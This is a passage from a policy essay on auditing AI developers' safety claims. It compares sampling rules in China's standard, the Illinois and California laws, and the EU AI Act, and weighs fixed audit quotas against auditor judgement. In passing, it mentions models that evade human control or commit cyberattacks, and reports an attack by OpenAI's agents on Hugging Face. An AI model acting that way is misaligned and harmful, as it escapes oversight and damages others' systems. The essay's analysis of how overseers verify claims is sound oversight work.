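The human check of training data allows 160 bad items out of 4,000. By the same calculation, a pass gives 95% confidence that no more than about 4.5% of the data contains a listed risk, which could still be 45 million texts in a collection of a billion. The software check would cover 100 million of those texts, so chance would hardly affect its result, but the software could make mistakes that make the result wrong.

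The appendix is much stricter about missing consent than about unacceptable content. If a company trains on personal information, the assessor checks at least 1,000 of those items, or 10% of them, and every item checked must have the person's consent or another legal basis. By the rule of three, finding no failures among 1,000 items implies that at most about 0.3% of all the personal items lack a legal basis. The consent rule may be stricter because an assessor can check whether a consent form is missing more easily than settle a dispute about what a text means.

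One rule comes close to requiring assessors to sample safety claims. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a company must randomly sample the content to estimate how much of it is illegal or "unhealthy", and it may not use the source if that share is above 5%. The company's record for each source is in effect a declared claim that the source meets this limit. According to the Standardization Administration of China's appendix, the assessor should randomly select at least 10% of these records, verify each one, and confirm that the company has used no source above the limit.

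A company with 240 sources would face 24 checks, and the assessor would probably miss a single false record, as she would with 240 safety claims. A company with 20 sources would face two checks, so even if a tenth of its records (two) were false, the assessor would usually miss both.

The standard requires a full check instead of sampling where mistakes seem most serious. People label training data to teach a model various skills, and a reviewer must approve every label meant to make the model's answers safer. For other labels, the company checks a sample from each batch. It must redo the batch if the sample contains inaccurate labels, and discard it if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy content. One failed sample can therefore force the company to redo or discard items that nobody has examined, but a batch is much easier to replace than a model.

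The research centre CSET, which published the English translation of the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

### Illinois lets the auditor decide

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law on the most powerful AI models. Its audit requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, these developers must each publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York already regulate the same kind of developer, but their transparency laws do not require an independent audit.

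The Illinois law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. Most of the 31 risks in the Chinese standard would fall outside this definition, and the Chinese test could miss most of the dangers the Illinois law covers.

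The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, requires a developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an old one. The summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". An auditor could use them to compile much of the list she would sample from.

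The list would be incomplete, though, because each developer's framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Suppose the developer in the running example counts only 5 of its 20 variants as new or substantially modified, and only 4 of its 12 risk domains as catastrophic. Its published summaries would then cover 20 of its 240 claims. The auditor could perhaps check all 20, but finding no problems would provide no direct evidence about the other 220. It might be more useful for her to first check whether any of the other 15 variants should also count as new or substantially modified.

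The audit covers the section of the law on safety frameworks, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In the engrossed text, that section also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole section therefore has a reason to check whether published safety claims are true, as well as whether the developer followed its own procedures. But a false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If the auditor finds that a claim about cyberattacks is false, she still has to judge whether the developer should have known that.

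The text doesn't give a minimum number of claims to check, a method of selection or a pass mark. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and report whether the developer has "substantially complied". Standards for financial audits let auditors choose a sample by judgement as well as by formula, so the reference to auditing standards doesn't set a number. The word "substantially" doesn't set one either, because two false claims among 240 might be a minor deviation if they concern property damage and a serious one if they concern biological weapons.

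The developer must give the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict her notes. The engrossed text doesn't mention running tests on a model, so an audit could consist largely of reading, the shallowest kind of check. An auditor who thinks she needs to run the model would have to argue that it is one of the "materials" she reasonably needs.

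The law does require the auditor to describe her methods and the information she reviewed, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. If she states how many claims she checked and how she chose them, readers can judge how much confidence to place in a clean result. But she might also satisfy the law by writing only that she "reviewed a selection of evaluations", from which readers would learn very little.

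The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a false safety statement is a first violation and the auditor has a 10% chance of exposing it, the maximum fine alone would make lying unprofitable only if the developer stood to gain less than about $110,000, by the deterrence condition for random audits. A published finding that a developer had misled people about catastrophic risk would probably cost it far more than the fine, which is a good reason to insist on clear reports.

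It is also uncertain who will do the work, a question the Illinois law leaves unanswered, according to an opinion column in The Korea Times (2026). Auditors must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor.

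### Voluntary checks in California

California has chosen to regulate the auditors first. On 9 September 2026 the governor approved a law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), that requires a state agency to set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must show that they can assess the risks of an AI system and have the necessary experts. They also propose the benchmarks, metrics and methods they would use.

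California's scheme doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. The law does offer developers a possible benefit, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, so neither scheme guarantees that anybody will check a particular developer.

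The law sets no sample size, so one verifier could propose checking 12 of a developer's 240 claims and another 120. The agency could reject the first proposal as inadequate, and the criteria it must publish might eventually include a minimum. Each verifier must also send the agency and the legislature an annual summary of its standards and methods, so the state will at least be able to compare them.

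A companion law requires the state to create a public register of AI auditors by 2029, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may offer or conduct the audits the law covers. They must meet independence standards and sign a statement that they followed the law's rules. People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the register. The digest includes no sample size or pass mark.

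Neither the engrossed Illinois text nor SB 813 sets a quota for safety claims. The older transparency laws in California and New York don't require an independent audit that a quota could apply to. The agency could add a quota without new legislation, since SB 813 directs it to revise its criteria as industry standards develop.

### Europe's checks for cause

Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows this when the documents a provider supplies don't show whether the provider is complying, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from its panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

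This gives the Commission much deeper access than Illinois expressly gives its auditors, but the checks are targeted. The article sets no schedule, minimum number of tests or share of claims to verify. A provider whose documents look complete may never face an evaluation, much as a device maker could avoid further file reviews under the proposed EU reform if nothing looked wrong. The code of practice also lets a provider skip outside evaluation of a risk before release by showing that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

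The possible fines are much larger, at up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. If the Commission had a 10% chance of exposing a false claim, the risk of that fine would outweigh a gain of up to about €33 million. Nobody knows the actual chance, because the Commission has only just acquired the power.

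The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or identifies people by their faces. These rules don't apply yet. When they do, providers of most systems on the act's main list will assess their own compliance. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that also assess medical devices, will mainly assess biometric systems, though providers of those systems can choose to assess themselves if they follow official standards.

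When a notified body takes part, it must assess the provider's quality management system and the technical file of each system submitted to it. It can ask for the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. For medium-risk medical devices, it would instead choose one device to represent a family. Assessing every submitted system is more thorough, but the act leaves providers to assess most other high-risk systems on the list themselves.

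### Proposals for deeper audits

The Illinois audit closely resembles an earlier proposal by Homewood and colleagues (2025), *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. In these reviews, a third party assesses whether a developer is following its own safety framework. The proposal includes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions, so that a company can begin with a limited review. Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance and reassure outsiders, but acknowledge the cost and the risk of leaking confidential information.

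Following a framework is different from making true claims. Suppose a framework promises a cyber test for every new model, and the developer runs the test but a faulty script stops it after ten minutes. A reviewer who asks whether the test took place will find that the developer complied. She will learn that the safety claim lacks proper evidence only if she looks at the logs. A developer could also skip a promised test and still be right that the model is harmless.

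The Frontier Model Forum's confirmatory assessments deal more directly with claims, because an outsider checks the developer's own results. But the assessors usually target particular results, so they can't estimate how many of the developer's other claims are false.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

- **Level 1** corresponds to the best current practice and is their recommended starting point for frontier AI in general. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
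- **Level 2** is their near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements, and look at risks across the whole company.
- **Level 3** is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Auditors at the higher levels take less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **Level 4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company.

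In the proposal's executive summary, breadth means the kinds of systems and risks an auditor examines, not a percentage of claims. One advantage is that an auditor who looks at the whole company might find a twenty-first variant that the developer left off its list, which no sample from the list could reveal. But two audits at the same level could involve very different numbers of checks. If a single lie about biological weapons counts as materially significant, random sampling is of little help at level 4, because the auditor would have to check nearly every claim or detect the lie some other way.

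Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents. With only an annual audit, as in Illinois, auditors might examine a model that the developer has already replaced.

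### What outsiders have rechecked so far

Published outside reviews have often focused on one model or safeguard, as in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Trajectory Labs' attacks on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1. Such reviews can be very thorough, but the reviewers don't choose claims at random from everything the developer has declared, so nobody can extrapolate from the results to the developer's other claims.

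The study by Moshood and colleagues came closer to an audit of a portfolio because it started from a list of published claims. Its results contradicted six of nine claims, but that two-thirds rate can't be applied to the developers' safety claims as a whole, because the nine were the ones that the study's altered prompts could address.

Outside investigations can also depend heavily on the company under investigation. METR investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, METR used about $400,000 worth of AI model access that OpenAI provided free. For the investigation, METR used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

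That sum is about 40% of the rough estimate for the computing cost of running a capability test eight times for each of the 240 claims. A small non-profit could hardly pay it for every investigation. The free access may have made a better investigation possible, but an auditor who depends on a company for free access is in a weak position if the company dislikes her questions. A legal right to the necessary access would solve part of this problem, but a rule about who pays would also be needed.

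### Fixed quotas or the auditor's judgement?

If every auditor had to check a fixed quota of claims, such as at least 36 of 240 chosen at random, a buyer or regulator could compare two clean reports without studying each auditor's methods. Developers could also budget and prepare for the work. Without a minimum, a developer that pays for its own audit has a reason to look for an undemanding auditor.

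Suppose 12 of the developer's claims are false. An auditor who checks 12 claims at random has a 47% chance of finding at least one false claim, and an auditor who checks 60 has a 97% chance. The smaller audit costs less. If neither auditor finds a false claim, both can truthfully report that they found no evidence of false claims, and the developer can publish either report.

Business groups have complained about a similar inconsistency. At a hearing on an earlier draft of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill was premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without clear standards would lead to "inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The Chamber opposed the bill on these grounds, but the lack of standards could also be a reason to write them sooner. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency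 Coalition, who supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the financial auditors that businesses already rely on.

The argument for judgement is that auditors learn things during an audit that no legislator could have anticipated. An auditor who finds a faulty script in one cyber test should look at the other 19 cyber claims, even if a quota requires her to check claims about elections instead. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to choose their methods and change the scope as problems emerge, because they worry that auditing could otherwise become "a checkbox exercise".

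Under the Chinese test, for example, a company can meet every numerical requirement while writing easy questions and failing completely on several risks. Legislators could fix these faults by having someone else write the questions and setting a pass mark for each risk, but a written rule will always leave some gaps that a company can exploit. It also goes out of date quickly. A sample of 1,000 questions may suit a chatbot that answers in seconds, but not an agent that needs hours for each task.

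A quota for claims could also make each check shallower. If an auditor has 20 working days to check 120 claims, she has to finish six a day and will probably read documents instead of rerunning tests. A law that sets such a quota therefore has to define what counts as a check. China's standard partly does this by stating which samples people must examine and which they can leave to software.

A quota would tell developers how many claims the auditor will check, but not which ones. The objection some people raise that quotas make audits predictable is therefore weaker than the previous one. In the inspection games described earlier, announcing the rate made honesty the developer's best choice, provided that the selection stayed secret.

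A regulator could combine approaches in one audit by requiring a minimum number of random checks and letting the auditor spend the rest of her time on claims she finds suspicious. As another safeguard, Brundage and colleagues suggest a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a body could notice if one auditor always checked far fewer claims than the others and ask her to justify it. It could hardly do this unless auditors recorded which claims they checked, which they skipped and why.
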